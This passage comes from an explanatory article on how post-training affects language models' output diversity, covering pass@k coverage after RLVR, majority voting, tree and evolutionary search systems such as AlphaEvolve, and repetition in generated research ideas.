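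The RL-trained models led when given one attempt, but according to the paper, the base models caught up on every benchmark after tens or hundreds of attempts and then moved ahead. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, an RL model called Oat-Zero started almost 30 points ahead of its base model but eventually fell behind. Tests on code and on questions about images gave similar results, although they isolate the effect of RLVR by comparing the RL models with the instruction-tuned models they started from, not with base models.

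The pattern resembles the first worked example. RLVR raised the model's chance of success on many problems from low to high, but it also increased the number of problems the model never solved. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The RL model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others as training went on.

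| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After 150 steps, the model had made most of its gain in single-attempt accuracy and had lost almost no coverage, so the loss came mainly from further training. Three other RL algorithms produced models that matched or slightly beat the base model at 256 attempts on the same problems.

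Two remedies didn't work. Yue and colleagues raised the RL model's temperature until its output was as unpredictable, token by token, as the base model's, but it still solved fewer problems at large k. Adding a KL penalty of strength 0.001 left single-attempt accuracy about the same but made pass@128 much lower. But a model trained on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, beat its base model at every number of attempts. SFT can therefore widen coverage when the examples contain methods the base model lacks, even though it usually makes a model's answers more alike.

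Crossover points vary widely. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, while Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained two general Qwen3 base models in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. All the RL models in the table were trained with the GRPO algorithm.

| Model | Benchmark | RL model still ahead at | Base model ahead at |
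|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 4 attempts | 8 attempts |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2025 | 8 attempts | 16 attempts |
| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2022–2025 | 128 attempts | 256 attempts (by 0.2 points) |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2022–2025 | 128 attempts | 256 attempts (by 1.5 points) |

Part of the difference may come from how often the models saw the same problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B went through its roughly 7,500 training problems about 20 times. The Qwen3-4B run drew 128 problems at each of 460 steps from a set of about 17,000, which is three or four passes. The models and benchmarks also differ, so this comparison can't establish the cause.

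### Training on problems the model already solves

In theory, RLVR need not reduce coverage. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, as the KL penalty weakens, the optimum approaches the base model with its wrong answers removed, which preserves the variety among correct answers. A model that reached this ideal would solve in one attempt every problem that the base model could ever solve, so any loss of coverage means that training fell short of it.

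In *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026) used a simulation to show one way that reinforcement learning can lose a type of correct answer. Their toy model had 300 possible answers, including two groups of correct ones that earned the same reward. At each step it drew 8, 16 or 32 answers and updated its probabilities. Chance favoured one group, which then appeared more often and earned more reward. In 92% of 900 runs, a group's expected number of appearances per step fell below one within 1,000 steps. Only 2.6% of those groups recovered in the next 200 steps, because an answer can earn reward only when it is drawn.

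Chen, Zheng and colleagues look at which problems the model trains on. In a typical setup, the model makes eight attempts at each training problem. If one attempt succeeds, the estimated chance of success is 1/8, and

pass@256 = 1 − (7/8)^256

which falls short of 1 by about 10^−15. More training on that problem can make success more reliable, but it can't noticeably raise pass@256. It does, however, keep concentrating probability on the solutions that the model already favours. The researchers call this overtraining. By this standard, most RLVR updates are overtraining, because most of them go to problems that the model has already solved at least once.

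A single success is weaker evidence of this than the formula suggests. A model with a true success rate of 0.5% on a problem has a pass@256 of only 72%, yet it has a 4% chance of solving the problem at least once in eight attempts. Eight attempts can also miss a problem that the model can solve. With a 5% success rate, the model fails all eight attempts 66% of the time, although its pass@256 is almost 1.

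The training results fit the account well. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks, Minerva and OlympiadBench, rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Over the whole run, the share of training problems the model solved at least seven times out of eight grew from 16% to 64%.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues also trained models on one group of problems at a time. Training only on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks, while training on problems with more successes tended to lower it further. A model can learn from a problem it never solves because this version of RLVR penalizes wrong answers, which moves probability towards alternatives. GRPO compares each attempt with the average for the same problem, so the model would learn nothing if all eight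 attempts failed.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues conclude that RLVR teaches models to solve new problems, but that losses elsewhere hide the gain. Their evidence is stronger for the losses than for the gains. Of 976 test problems, the base model solved 711 at least once in 256 attempts. After ordinary RLVR training, the model solved 38 problems that the base model had not, but failed to solve 152 of the original 711. Some of these changes are luck, since a problem solved once in 256 attempts may easily go unsolved in the next 256. Luck is a less likely explanation for problems with at least five successes. If training had changed nothing, five successes would all come before training only 3% of the time, and all after it equally rarely. Of the 38 gains, 3 had at least five successes after training, while 32 of the 152 losses had at least five before it. The rise in coverage from training only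 on unsolved problems is also ambiguous, because penalizing wrong answers can increase coverage by spreading a model's attempts more widely, without teaching it a new method.

Their proposed remedy, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), weights each training problem by how much it could still add to coverage. For a problem with success rate p, pass@k rises with p at a rate of k(1 − p)^(k−1). Since p is unknown, BBG first treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, revises this using the eight observed attempts, and averages the rate over the resulting distribution. With k set to 16, problems with no successes get a relative weight of 67%, those with one success 23%, those with two 7% and those with three 2%. Problems with four or more successes get no update.

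The table compares BBG with the method it builds on, a form of RLVR that weights rewards for correct answers less than penalties for wrong ones. Each cell shows pass@1, then pass@256.

| Training | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | Minerva | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 64.5 / 96.2 | 28.5 / 78.5 | 24.4 / 80.9 | 7.4 / 53.3 |
| 20 passes | 76.5 / 94.4 | 38.5 / 73.7 | 38.9 / 77.9 | 9.7 / 53.3 |
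| Stopped after 5 passes | 74.0 / 96.6 | 36.3 / 77.4 | 36.0 / 79.4 | 9.1 / 53.3 |
| BBG | 75.6 / 96.6 | 37.1 / 78.5 | 37.1 / 81.1 | 9.9 / 63.3 |

BBG kept most of the gain at one attempt and matched or beat the base model at 256 attempts on all four benchmarks. Stopping early did nearly as well on OlympiadBench and needed no new method. The 10-point gain on AIME amounts to three problems out of 30, and each method had only one training run, so small differences between the last two rows mean little. (Other training objectives can also preserve variety: Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, reward the best of several samples directly.)

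Accuracy gains can also be separated from coverage losses after training. Zhang, Lu and colleagues let a base model write each answer but used the RL model's top token wherever the two models' top choices differed, at about 4% of tokens. For Qwen3-4B, the hybrid solved 19.0% of AIME problems in one attempt, compared with 10.3% for the base model and 19.8% for the RL model. At 256 attempts, it solved 67.5%, compared with about 61.5% for each model alone. Randomly choosing one model to write each whole answer, with the RL model writing 92% of them, matched the hybrid's single-attempt accuracy but solved only 61.5% at 256 attempts.

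The same study provides evidence that RLVR does more than sharpen the base model. Sharpening the model directly, by sampling whole answers in proportion to their original probability raised to the fourth power, improved accuracy on MATH-500 by 2 points, while RLVR improved it by 13. On AIME, direct sharpening gave no consistent gain.

### Lucky guesses at large k

Some of the base models' advantage on AIME at large numbers of attempts could be luck, because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would solve about 23% of the problems within 256 attempts and 64% within 1,024. Guessing also helps a varied model more than a narrow one, since its guesses cover more of the possible answers. In 16 attempts at an AIME problem, Zhang, Lu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter base model gave 9.4 different final answers on average, and its RL version gave 8.0.

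On the project page for *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue and colleagues accept that AIME results at 1,024 attempts can be noisy. They point out that the same pattern appears in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test, and on MATH-500, where many answers are fractions, roots or expressions. They also read the models' working on 25 GSM8K problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one correct solution with valid reasoning for 24 of them.

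The AIME 2024 analysis excluded problems that the model sometimes got right without reasoning, which left 18 of the 30. Among the hardest of these, the base model solved seven and the RL model six. When only problems with clearly valid reasoning were counted, the totals fell to five and four, so the base model kept its lead of one problem.

The early crossovers are better evidence than any result at 1,024 attempts. In Chen, Zheng and colleagues' results on MATH-500, the base model was already ahead at eight attempts, by 88.2% to 86.6%. Eight guesses at an answer with roots and fractions will rarely succeed, so guesswork can't easily explain this crossover, though it may exaggerate the effect on AIME.

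Pass@k can mislead at small k as well. Base models often find the right answer but present it in the wrong format. When Chen, Zheng and colleagues accepted a correct answer from any marked box in the response, the base model's scores improved on every benchmark. Part of RLVR's apparent gain with one attempt may therefore come from learning the expected answer format.

A more basic difficulty is that no finite number of samples reveals everything a model can solve. The AceReason-Nemotron paper reported that, within 64 samples, its RL model solved four AIME 2024 problems that the starting model had missed. Yue and colleagues then found that the starting model solved three of them within 1,024 samples and the fourth within 5,120. They take this as evidence that the model had the ability before RL. But random guessing would find a given AIME answer within 5,120 attempts 99% of the time, so their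 case depends on their examples of valid reasoning. Even if they are right, a model that needs 64 samples is far more useful than one that needs thousands.

The effect of much longer RL training remains disputed. Zhang, Lu and colleagues cite ProRL (2025), whose title includes the claim that prolonged reinforcement learning "expands reasoning boundaries". The longer runs described above suggest the opposite, but they reused a few thousand mathematics problems, and a longer run on new, harder problems could give a different result. The overtraining account predicts this, because the model would still have coverage to gain on such problems. Yue and colleagues report in their conference slides that their conclusion also held in a preliminary test on Magistral Medium, a strong reasoning model from mid-2025. They don't rule out a different result with larger models and more training data, and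 most of the evidence so far comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters.

### When the majority is wrong

Without a verifier, a user can sample several answers and take a majority vote. The usual argument for voting assumes that errors are independent. If 15 answers each have a 60% chance of being right and their errors are independent, the majority is right 79% of the time. If the answers all share the same errors, the majority is no more accurate than a single answer.

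Samples from a model are drawn independently, but they all reflect the same misconceptions. The accuracy of majority voting therefore depends on how the model's wrong answers are distributed. Suppose two models each answer a question correctly 40% of the time. One spreads its mistakes evenly over 12 wrong answers, while the other always makes the same mistake. With 15 votes, the first model's most common answer is correct over 90% of the time and the second's only 21% of the time. Pass@k doesn't capture this difference, since both models have a pass@15 of 99.95%.

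As the number of votes grows, the accuracy of majority voting approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct. With many votes, the base model from the first worked example, which has a 5% success rate, would therefore fail on every problem where it gave some wrong answer more than 5% of the time, however large its lead in pass@100.

Sharpening can also change which answer wins the vote. Suppose a model reaches the correct answer through ten different solutions, each with a probability of 5%, and one wrong answer through a single solution with a probability of 30%, with the rest spread thinly over other answers. The correct answer wins by 50% to 30%. If training squares the odds between whole solutions, the wrong answer becomes 3.6 times as likely as the correct one, because each correct solution was less likely than the wrong one. In this example, losing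 variety among solutions makes the vote fail, even though all the correct solutions end in the same answer.

Results from real models are mixed. In Olmo 3, voting added about twice as many points to a varied model's algebra score as to that of a narrower model with equal accuracy. But when Zhang, Lu and colleagues took 16 votes on each of their 120 AIME problems, voting helped the 4-billion-parameter base model and the RL model about equally. The base model got 20 problems right and the RL model 31, which were gains of 6.7 and 6.5 percentage points over their average single-sample accuracy. The gains were similar even though RLVR had reduced the number of different openings per 16 answers from 15.6 to 3.2. With so few problems, a moderate difference between the two gains could have gone unnoticed.

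### Budgets and verifiers in practice

Most people who use an assistant see one answer, and with a single sample the post-trained model does better in every comparison here. Majority voting over 8 to 16 samples is practical for harder questions, and the evidence at that scale mostly favours the RL model too. The main exception is heavily repeated training like that of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where the base model took the lead within 16 attempts, but only with a perfect verifier.

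Drawing 256 or more samples per problem makes sense when an answer is valuable, but it takes considerable compute even with small models. Zhang, Lu and colleagues needed about 1,012 GPU-hours to draw 256 hybrid answers to each of 120 problems, or more than eight GPU-hours per problem, although their method runs two models at once.

Comparing models at equal sample counts also understates the case for base models, because their answers can be shorter. On AIME, the 4-billion-parameter base model's answers averaged 3,248 tokens and the RL model's 6,504, so the base model can generate twice as many samples with the same number of tokens. It solves 52.5% of the problems with 128 samples, while the RL model solves 51.9% with 64. Comparing at equal token counts therefore roughly halves the number of base samples needed to match the RL model.

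The lack of a reliable verifier usually limits best-of-n sampling more than the sampling budget does. Mathematics benchmarks come with an answer key, but someone with a new problem doesn't have one. Yue and colleagues say they use pass@k to explore which problems a model can solve, not to measure practical usefulness. Large-k results apply most directly to formal proofs, which a program can check, and to programming tasks with thorough tests. Weak tests accept some wrong programs, which does the most harm to models that produce more of them. For essays or advice, a learned reward model normally does the scoring, and these experiments don't test whether a base model would overtake its fine-tuned counterpart under that kind of scoring.

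If a developer can keep an early RLVR checkpoint, the base model is seldom the best choice, even with a reliable verifier and a large sampling budget. In Chen, Zheng and colleagues' experiment, the checkpoint from the fifth training pass came within 2 points of the base model's pass@256 on all four benchmarks and had higher single-attempt accuracy on each. Users can rarely choose an early checkpoint because many developers release only the final model.

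## Tree search and evolutionary search

Best-of-n sampling starts every answer from the same prompt, so a failed attempt does nothing to improve the next one. A tree search instead extends promising partial answers or revises complete ones, and an evolutionary search keeps a collection of programs and repeatedly has a model edit the better ones. Both build on earlier attempts, so a model that keeps proposing the same few steps can waste most of the compute.

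### How duplicates multiply

Suppose a tree search samples ten next steps from a model at every point and goes three levels deep. It reaches 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 different paths if the ten steps always differ, but only 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 if each set of ten contains just two distinct ideas. In the second case, the model still writes 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 steps, of which only 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 are different.

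Removing duplicates at each level would cut the 1,110 steps to 10 + 20 + 40 = 70, but the search would still reach only the same eight paths. It could find a solution on any other path only if the model proposed different steps.

The loss of output diversity matters less when a scorer guides the search, because the search can abandon bad paths early and rarely needs a thousand full candidates. The search also benefits more from two good candidates at each step than from ten bad ones. But if both candidates share a flaw, the scorer can't select one without it.

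### Searching over plans

*Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (Wang, Cassano and colleagues, 2024) introduced PlanSearch, an early attempt to get more varied steps by searching over ideas instead of code. The researchers had noticed that repeated samples often changed minor details of a program but kept the same mistaken idea. To see how much the idea mattered, they had GPT-4o-mini write five plans for each of 75 programming problems, then 25 programs from each plan. Programs from the same plan tended to all pass or all fail, so extra samples from a bad plan are nearly useless, even if their code looks different.

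PlanSearch first asks a model for observations about the problem, usually three to six. It then forms every set of up to two observations, including the empty set, so four observations give 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 sets. Each set goes into a new prompt that asks for further observations, and PlanSearch combines those in the same way. If every prompt yields four more, there are 11 × 11 = 121 combinations. The model turns each combination into a plan, writes a second plan assuming the first is wrong, and converts all 242 plans into code. In practice, the method produced 300 to 400 programs per problem.

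Many of the observations may be false, but they make nearly every prompt different. This helps a model with narrow outputs, just as varied seed documents do in synthetic data generation.

The table shows results on recent competition problems from LiveCodeBench. The last three columns give the share of problems that at least one of 200 programs solved. In the "plan first" column, the model wrote a separate plan before each program, without combining observations.

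| Model | One attempt | Repeated sampling | Plan first | PlanSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.0% | 53.3% | 59.4% | 64.9% |
| GPT-4o | 41.3% | 60.6% | 70.4% | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 41.4% | 53.2% | 65.9% | 70.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.3% | 55.6% | 70.2% | 77.0% |
| o1-mini | 69.5% | 90.8% | 91.2% | 91.3% |

For the first four models, writing a plan first accounted for more than half of PlanSearch's advantage over repeated sampling. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse than GPT-4o with repeated sampling but better with PlanSearch. Evidently it could produce many solutions that it hardly ever produced when asked for code directly, which supports the view that much of the variety survives post-training. The reasoning model o1-mini gained almost nothing, perhaps because it already solved nine in ten problems.

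PlanSearch uses about 1,428 tokens per program, compared with 244 for repeated sampling, so the table's comparison lets it generate almost six times as much text. At equal token counts, it did better only above about 10,000 tokens per problem, which is enough for 7 PlanSearch programs or 41 from repeated sampling. It also often lowered the success rate of a single attempt.

Wang and colleagues found that methods that produced more varied ideas gained more from search. They measured variety as the share of program pairs that a judge model labeled as different in approach, and gain as the relative improvement from one attempt to 200. Part of this correlation may come from how they measured gain, because a method that lowers single-attempt accuracy shows a larger relative gain even if its accuracy at 200 attempts stays the same.

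They also used repeated sampling to compare the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite. On two sets of shorter problems, every base model eventually matched or overtook its instruct version. On LiveCodeBench, only the DeepSeek base model did. These crossovers resemble those in best-of-n sampling, but they don't show that a base model would do better inside PlanSearch, which depends on the model following a long chain of instructions.

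### Choosing between a new answer and a revision

PlanSearch makes its plans without running any code. When a program can score each attempt, a search can use those scores to choose its next model call. *Wider or Deeper?* (Misaki, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) proposes adaptive branching Monte Carlo tree search (AB-MCTS), which repeatedly chooses between asking for a fresh answer and refining an existing one. It predicts a range of scores for each option, draws one score at random from each range, and takes the option with the highest draw, so options with uncertain outcomes can still be chosen.

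One version of the method estimates how much fresh answers differ in quality. Suppose fresh answers average 0.4 out of 1, and a refinement of the best existing answer should score 0.6. If the predicted scores of fresh answers have a standard deviation of 0.2, a fresh answer beats the refinement in about 16% of draws, treating the 0.6 as certain. If the model's answers are so alike that the standard deviation is 0.05, a fresh answer wins about once in 30,000 draws. With a narrow model, the search would soon stop generating new answers and refine the ones it has. This avoids duplicates but works poorly if all the existing answers start from the same wrong idea. The method also uses only scores, so it would treat ten different ideas with equal scores much like ten copies of one idea.

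AB-MCTS solved more competition programming problems than repeated sampling or a tree search fixed at five children per step, at least with larger budgets. With DeepSeek-V3, the methods performed about equally until the budget exceeded 64 calls. On three machine learning competitions, AB-MCTS mostly did better than repeated sampling, but one version did slightly worse on one competition.

Sakana AI's *Inference-Time Scaling and Collective Intelligence for Frontier AI* describes a further test on 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model must infer a rule from a few examples. With up to 250 calls per puzzle, repeated sampling from OpenAI's o4-mini found a correct solution to 23% of the puzzles and AB-MCTS to 27.5%, a difference of about five puzzles. When AB-MCTS could also call Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, it found correct solutions to more than 30%.

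Some of that last gain may simply come from adding capable models. But adding DeepSeek-R1 increased the number of solvable puzzles even though it did not do especially well alone. On one puzzle that no single model had solved, o4-mini wrote a wrong solution that the other two models used as a hint to reach the right one. A second model can supply ideas that the first rarely produces, even if both have lost variety in post-training. Finding a solution was also easier than recognizing it, and the success rate was only 19.2% when a simple rule picked two final answers per puzzle.

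### Keeping a population of programs

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes an evolutionary system of the same name from Google DeepMind. A user supplies a starting program and code that scores any new version. The system picks a stored program to improve and several others as inspiration, puts them in a prompt with their scores, and asks a model for an edit. It then runs the edited program and stores it with the result. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which applies AlphaEvolve to many more problems, describes the language model's role as introducing variation. A model with narrow outputs seems badly suited to that role, but the rest of the system also introduces some of the variation.

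Test results give the model new information. A model that always writes the same first program may still write a different second one once the prompt includes the error from the first. The prompts also change as the system draws different programs from its store, and users can add alternative wordings for the system to choose from at random.

AlphaEvolve's program store protects unusual programs. It draws on MAP-Elites, which sorts programs by their traits and keeps the best of each kind, so a short program can survive even if a longer one scores higher. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives length and complexity as examples of such traits. AlphaEvolve also borrows from island models, in which separate groups of programs evolve in parallel. Novikov and colleagues found that optimizing several scores often improved results even on the one score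 they cared about. They suggest that programs that do well on different scores tend to differ in structure, so showing them to the model leads to more varied proposals.

AlphaEvolve used post-trained Gemini 2.0 models. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. Removing either the evolutionary loop or the context in the prompts made results worse. But without the loop, the system also can't build on its own improvements, so removing it doesn't isolate the value of variety. Stronger underlying models also gave better results, which suggests that greater ability can outweigh any loss of diversity that comes with it.

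Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, come closer to isolating variety. They tested parts of their own open-source system on a geometry problem: fitting 26 circles into a square so that their radii add up to as much as possible. One test compared ways of picking the program to edit. Always editing the best program gave fast early progress that soon stopped. ShinkaEvolve's own rule did better over the whole run. It gives each program a weight of

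(performance factor) / (1 + number of earlier edits)

where the performance factor runs from 0 to 1 and is 0.5 for a program of median score. A strong program with a factor of 0.9 and eight earlier edits gets a weight of 0.1, while an untouched median program gets 0.5 and is five times as likely to be chosen. Because both rules build on earlier programs, the result is good evidence that spreading the edits over a population helps.

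A second test removed the novelty filter, which compares the embedding of each proposed program with those already stored and rejects any with a similarity above 0.95. Results became much worse, which is direct evidence that near-identical proposals hinder the search. Having a model judge novelty in addition to the filter helped little.

The evidence for mixing models is weaker. A fixed mix did moderately better than GPT-5-nano alone, but GPT-5-nano is a small model, so the stronger models in the mix may explain the difference. Lange and colleagues also tried shifting calls towards whichever models had produced the largest improvements. They describe the benefit over a fixed mix as significant in the text, but write "slightly improves" in the figure caption.

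### Where the cost goes

A novelty filter reduces the harm from a narrow model partly by replacing wasted evaluations with extra model calls. ShinkaEvolve beat AlphaEvolve's circle packing within 150 program evaluations, but that count excludes proposals the filter rejected before evaluation, each of which took a model call to write. If four in five proposals were duplicates, as in the tree example, 150 evaluations would require about 750 proposals. This can still be worthwhile when testing a program takes far more compute than writing it, as in another ShinkaEvolve experiment, where every evaluation meant training a language model with 556 million parameters.

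Filters and populations also leave a lot of repetition. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examined 121 runs of four evolutionary systems, including ShinkaEvolve, on mathematics and programming tasks. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines the models added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. This share grew during 118 of the runs. Some of this is ordinary trial and error, since undoing a bad edit also restores deleted lines. But most of the budget went to branches that contributed nothing to the best program, which was typically four to six edits away from the starting one.

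The most common edits changed numerical settings. Edits to a program's structure were rarer but more likely to raise the score. Pelleriti and colleagues then used a standard optimizer to tune the settings of programs taken from the middle of runs, with only 24 evaluations per program. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the full run. On these mathematical tasks, much of the later search was therefore an inefficient way to tune numbers. In programming contests, ShinkaEvolve improved strong starting solutions by about 2.3% on average but similarly stayed close to their original algorithms.

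None of these experiments shows how much of the repetition comes from post-training. A base model might repeat itself too, or propose more varied edits that mostly fail to run. Separating these possibilities would require running a base model and its post-trained version in the same evolutionary loop and counting every model call, including those whose edits are rejected. Without that comparison, we know that search systems can compensate for a model's low output diversity, but not how many fewer calls they would need with a more varied model.

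### The unit distance result

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had found a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had long believed that arrangements based on a square grid essentially maximized the number of such pairs.

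The model was almost certainly post-trained, since a base model would not reliably work on a problem when asked to. Whatever search method it used, it had to find a rare correct idea among many wrong ones and go against the prevailing belief about this problem. This refutes the claims that tuned models can't search well and that they can produce only conventional answers.

However, a solved problem doesn't show how hard the search was. A model that succeeds once in ten attempts and one that succeeds once in 10,000 can find the same proof, but the second needs a thousand times as many attempts on average. A list of solved problems also leaves out those on which the same models failed. A more varied model of equal ability might have found the counterexample sooner or solved problems that this one could not, or it might have used up its attempts on varied mistakes. Outsiders can't easily find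 out because, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, the model behind the unit distance result is not available to the public.

Mathematics also suits this kind of search because it has checkable answers, which help here as they do in best-of-n sampling. Novikov and colleagues restrict AlphaEvolve to problems that a program can score, which rules out tasks where someone has to test an idea by running an experiment by hand.

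## Generating research ideas and red-team test cases

Most research ideas can't be scored until someone tries them, so researchers usually ask a model for a long list and pick from it. Red-team testers, who look for inputs that make a model misbehave, also want a long list, because each kind of failure needs its own fix. In both tasks, a duplicate of a good item adds almost nothing.

### Counting duplicates

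Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024), in *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, had GPT-4 propose products for college students that could sell for under $50. They treated two ideas as duplicates if their embeddings had a similarity of at least 0.8. Two travel sewing kits scored 0.82 and counted as one idea, while a gel seat cushion and a memory-foam one scored 0.74 and counted as two.

New ideas become rarer as the list grows, just as a biologist who marks every fish and throws it back catches more and more marked ones. If a model draws from T equally likely ideas, the chance that the next one is new after N draws is about

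e^(−N/T)

Meincke and colleagues found that 13.8% of the ideas in a run of about 1,200 were repeats, and estimated from this that their basic prompt could produce about 3,700 distinct ideas. With a pool of that size, a model would need about 2,560 draws to find half of the ideas and about 8,500 to find 90%.

Real models, however, produce some ideas much more often than others. In a sample of about 1,200 ideas from all the prompts, a collapsible laundry hamper appeared 30 times. If 3,700 ideas were equally likely, each would appear about 0.3 times on average in a sample this size. The extra repeats make the estimate of T too low. The model can probably generate more than 3,700 ideas, but the rare ones would take much longer to appear than the formula implies.

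An early count of distinct research ideas looks far worse. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 4,000 short ideas on each of several topics in language-model research. Each prompt included ten randomly chosen papers and the titles of all earlier ideas, with an instruction not to repeat them. The researchers then removed duplicates, again with a cut-off of 0.8 but a different embedding model, which left about 5%, or 200 ideas per topic. If those 200 had been equally likely, the first 600 attempts would have found 95% of them.

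Some of the other 95% may not have been duplicates. The researchers chose the cut-off by inspecting pairs of ideas, but a filter compares each new idea with every idea it has kept. If 1% of pairs of different ideas score above the cut-off, and the matches are independent, a new idea compared with 200 others has an 87% chance of matching at least one by accident. A cut-off that looks accurate on pairs can therefore discard many original ideas from a large pool.

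Despite the repetition, experts rated the model's best ideas as more novel than human ones. Si and colleagues had a model rank the remaining ideas, and 79 researchers reviewed the top ones alongside ideas from 49 human experts, without knowing which were which. The model's ideas averaged 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the experts' 4.84, with no significant difference in feasibility or overall score. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas from both sources, and reviewers scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, and the human ideas ended up scoring higher on many of them. Counting distinct ideas that look good on paper may therefore overstate effective diversity.

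### Repetition within and between models

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured repetition in responses to requests that people had sent to a chatbot. The researchers started with 37,426 short English messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations, and used GPT-4o to find those with more than one good answer. The resulting dataset, Infinity-Chat, contains 26,070 open-ended requests. About 58% involve creative content and 15% involve brainstorming.

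The researchers picked 100 of the requests and sampled 50 answers to each from more than 70 models, using a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9. In 79% of model-request pairs, the average similarity among the answers was above 0.8. Min-p sampling at a temperature of 2.0 reduced the most extreme repetition, but 61% of pairs still scored above 0.8.

Different models also gave similar answers, with the average similarity between two models ranging from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o shared whole phrases in an advertisement for phone cases. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight of the 25 models that the paper covers in detail.

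This agreement matters because an obvious remedy for one repetitive model is to add others. If m models contribute equally to a large pool, its average distance is

(average distance within a model) / m + (average distance between models) × (1 − 1/m)

Adding models to a pool moves its diversity towards the distance between different models' outputs, but never past it. If every model compares time to a river, a pool of a hundred models will repeat the same comparison.

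Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, accept much of the data but dispute what it means. The original paper used answers to unrelated prompts as its baseline, and these score about 0.1 for similarity. Two answers to the same prompt share a topic and usually a format, so they will score higher even if their ideas have nothing in common. Schaeffer and colleagues used the original answers to estimate the similarity between answers that give different ideas in response to the same prompt. The median was 0.70 when a language model identified the ideas and 0.72 when a clustering program did. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8.

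By this standard, a similarity of 0.71 between two models is about what we would expect if they always gave different ideas, so mixing the least similar models may still help considerably. But 61% of the original pairs scored above 0.8, two to three times the share among pairs of different ideas, so some excess similarity remains. Nobody knows how much of this excess people would also show. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three of the prompts but suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

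Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the paper's best-known example, in which 25 models' metaphors about time seemed to form two groups, rivers and weavers. In 2,150 answers that the original researchers shared, 90% used a river, 4.5% a thief and 3.3% weaving, and the rest used many rarer images. These answers are more concentrated than two equal groups would be, although time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested. In fresh answers from 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, the average similarity between answers from the same model was still about 0.8.

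Schaeffer and colleagues argue that better prompts could bring out more of the rarer images, since these appear even with a plain prompt. They tested five rewordings of the prompt, including one that asked the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés. The rewordings increased variety on most embedding measures, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that was not statistically significant. Much of the measured gain could therefore come from different wording of the same ideas.

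*Artificial Hivemind* doesn't establish what causes the repetition, and it doesn't compare base models with their post-trained versions. Another of its experiments suggests how preference tuning could contribute. The researchers collected 31,250 human judgements of answers, with 25 people judging each item. Reward models agreed less with people when the answers were of similar quality, so training on their scores could arbitrarily favour one of two equally good answers. Some of the drop in agreement is unavoidable, however, because any correlation weakens when the items being compared differ less.

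### Prompts, personas and larger pools

Meincke and colleagues compared 35 ways of asking GPT-4 for product ideas, and most made little difference to how similar the ideas were. Average similarity was 0.377 with the basic prompt, 0.387 when a *Harvard Business Review* article on brainstorming was added, and 0.432 when the model was told how similar its earlier ideas were. One prompt seemed to work much better. With it, the model listed 100 short titles, revised them to be bolder and more different, and only then wrote descriptions. These ideas had a similarity of 0.255, close to the 0.243 of a pool of ideas from many students.

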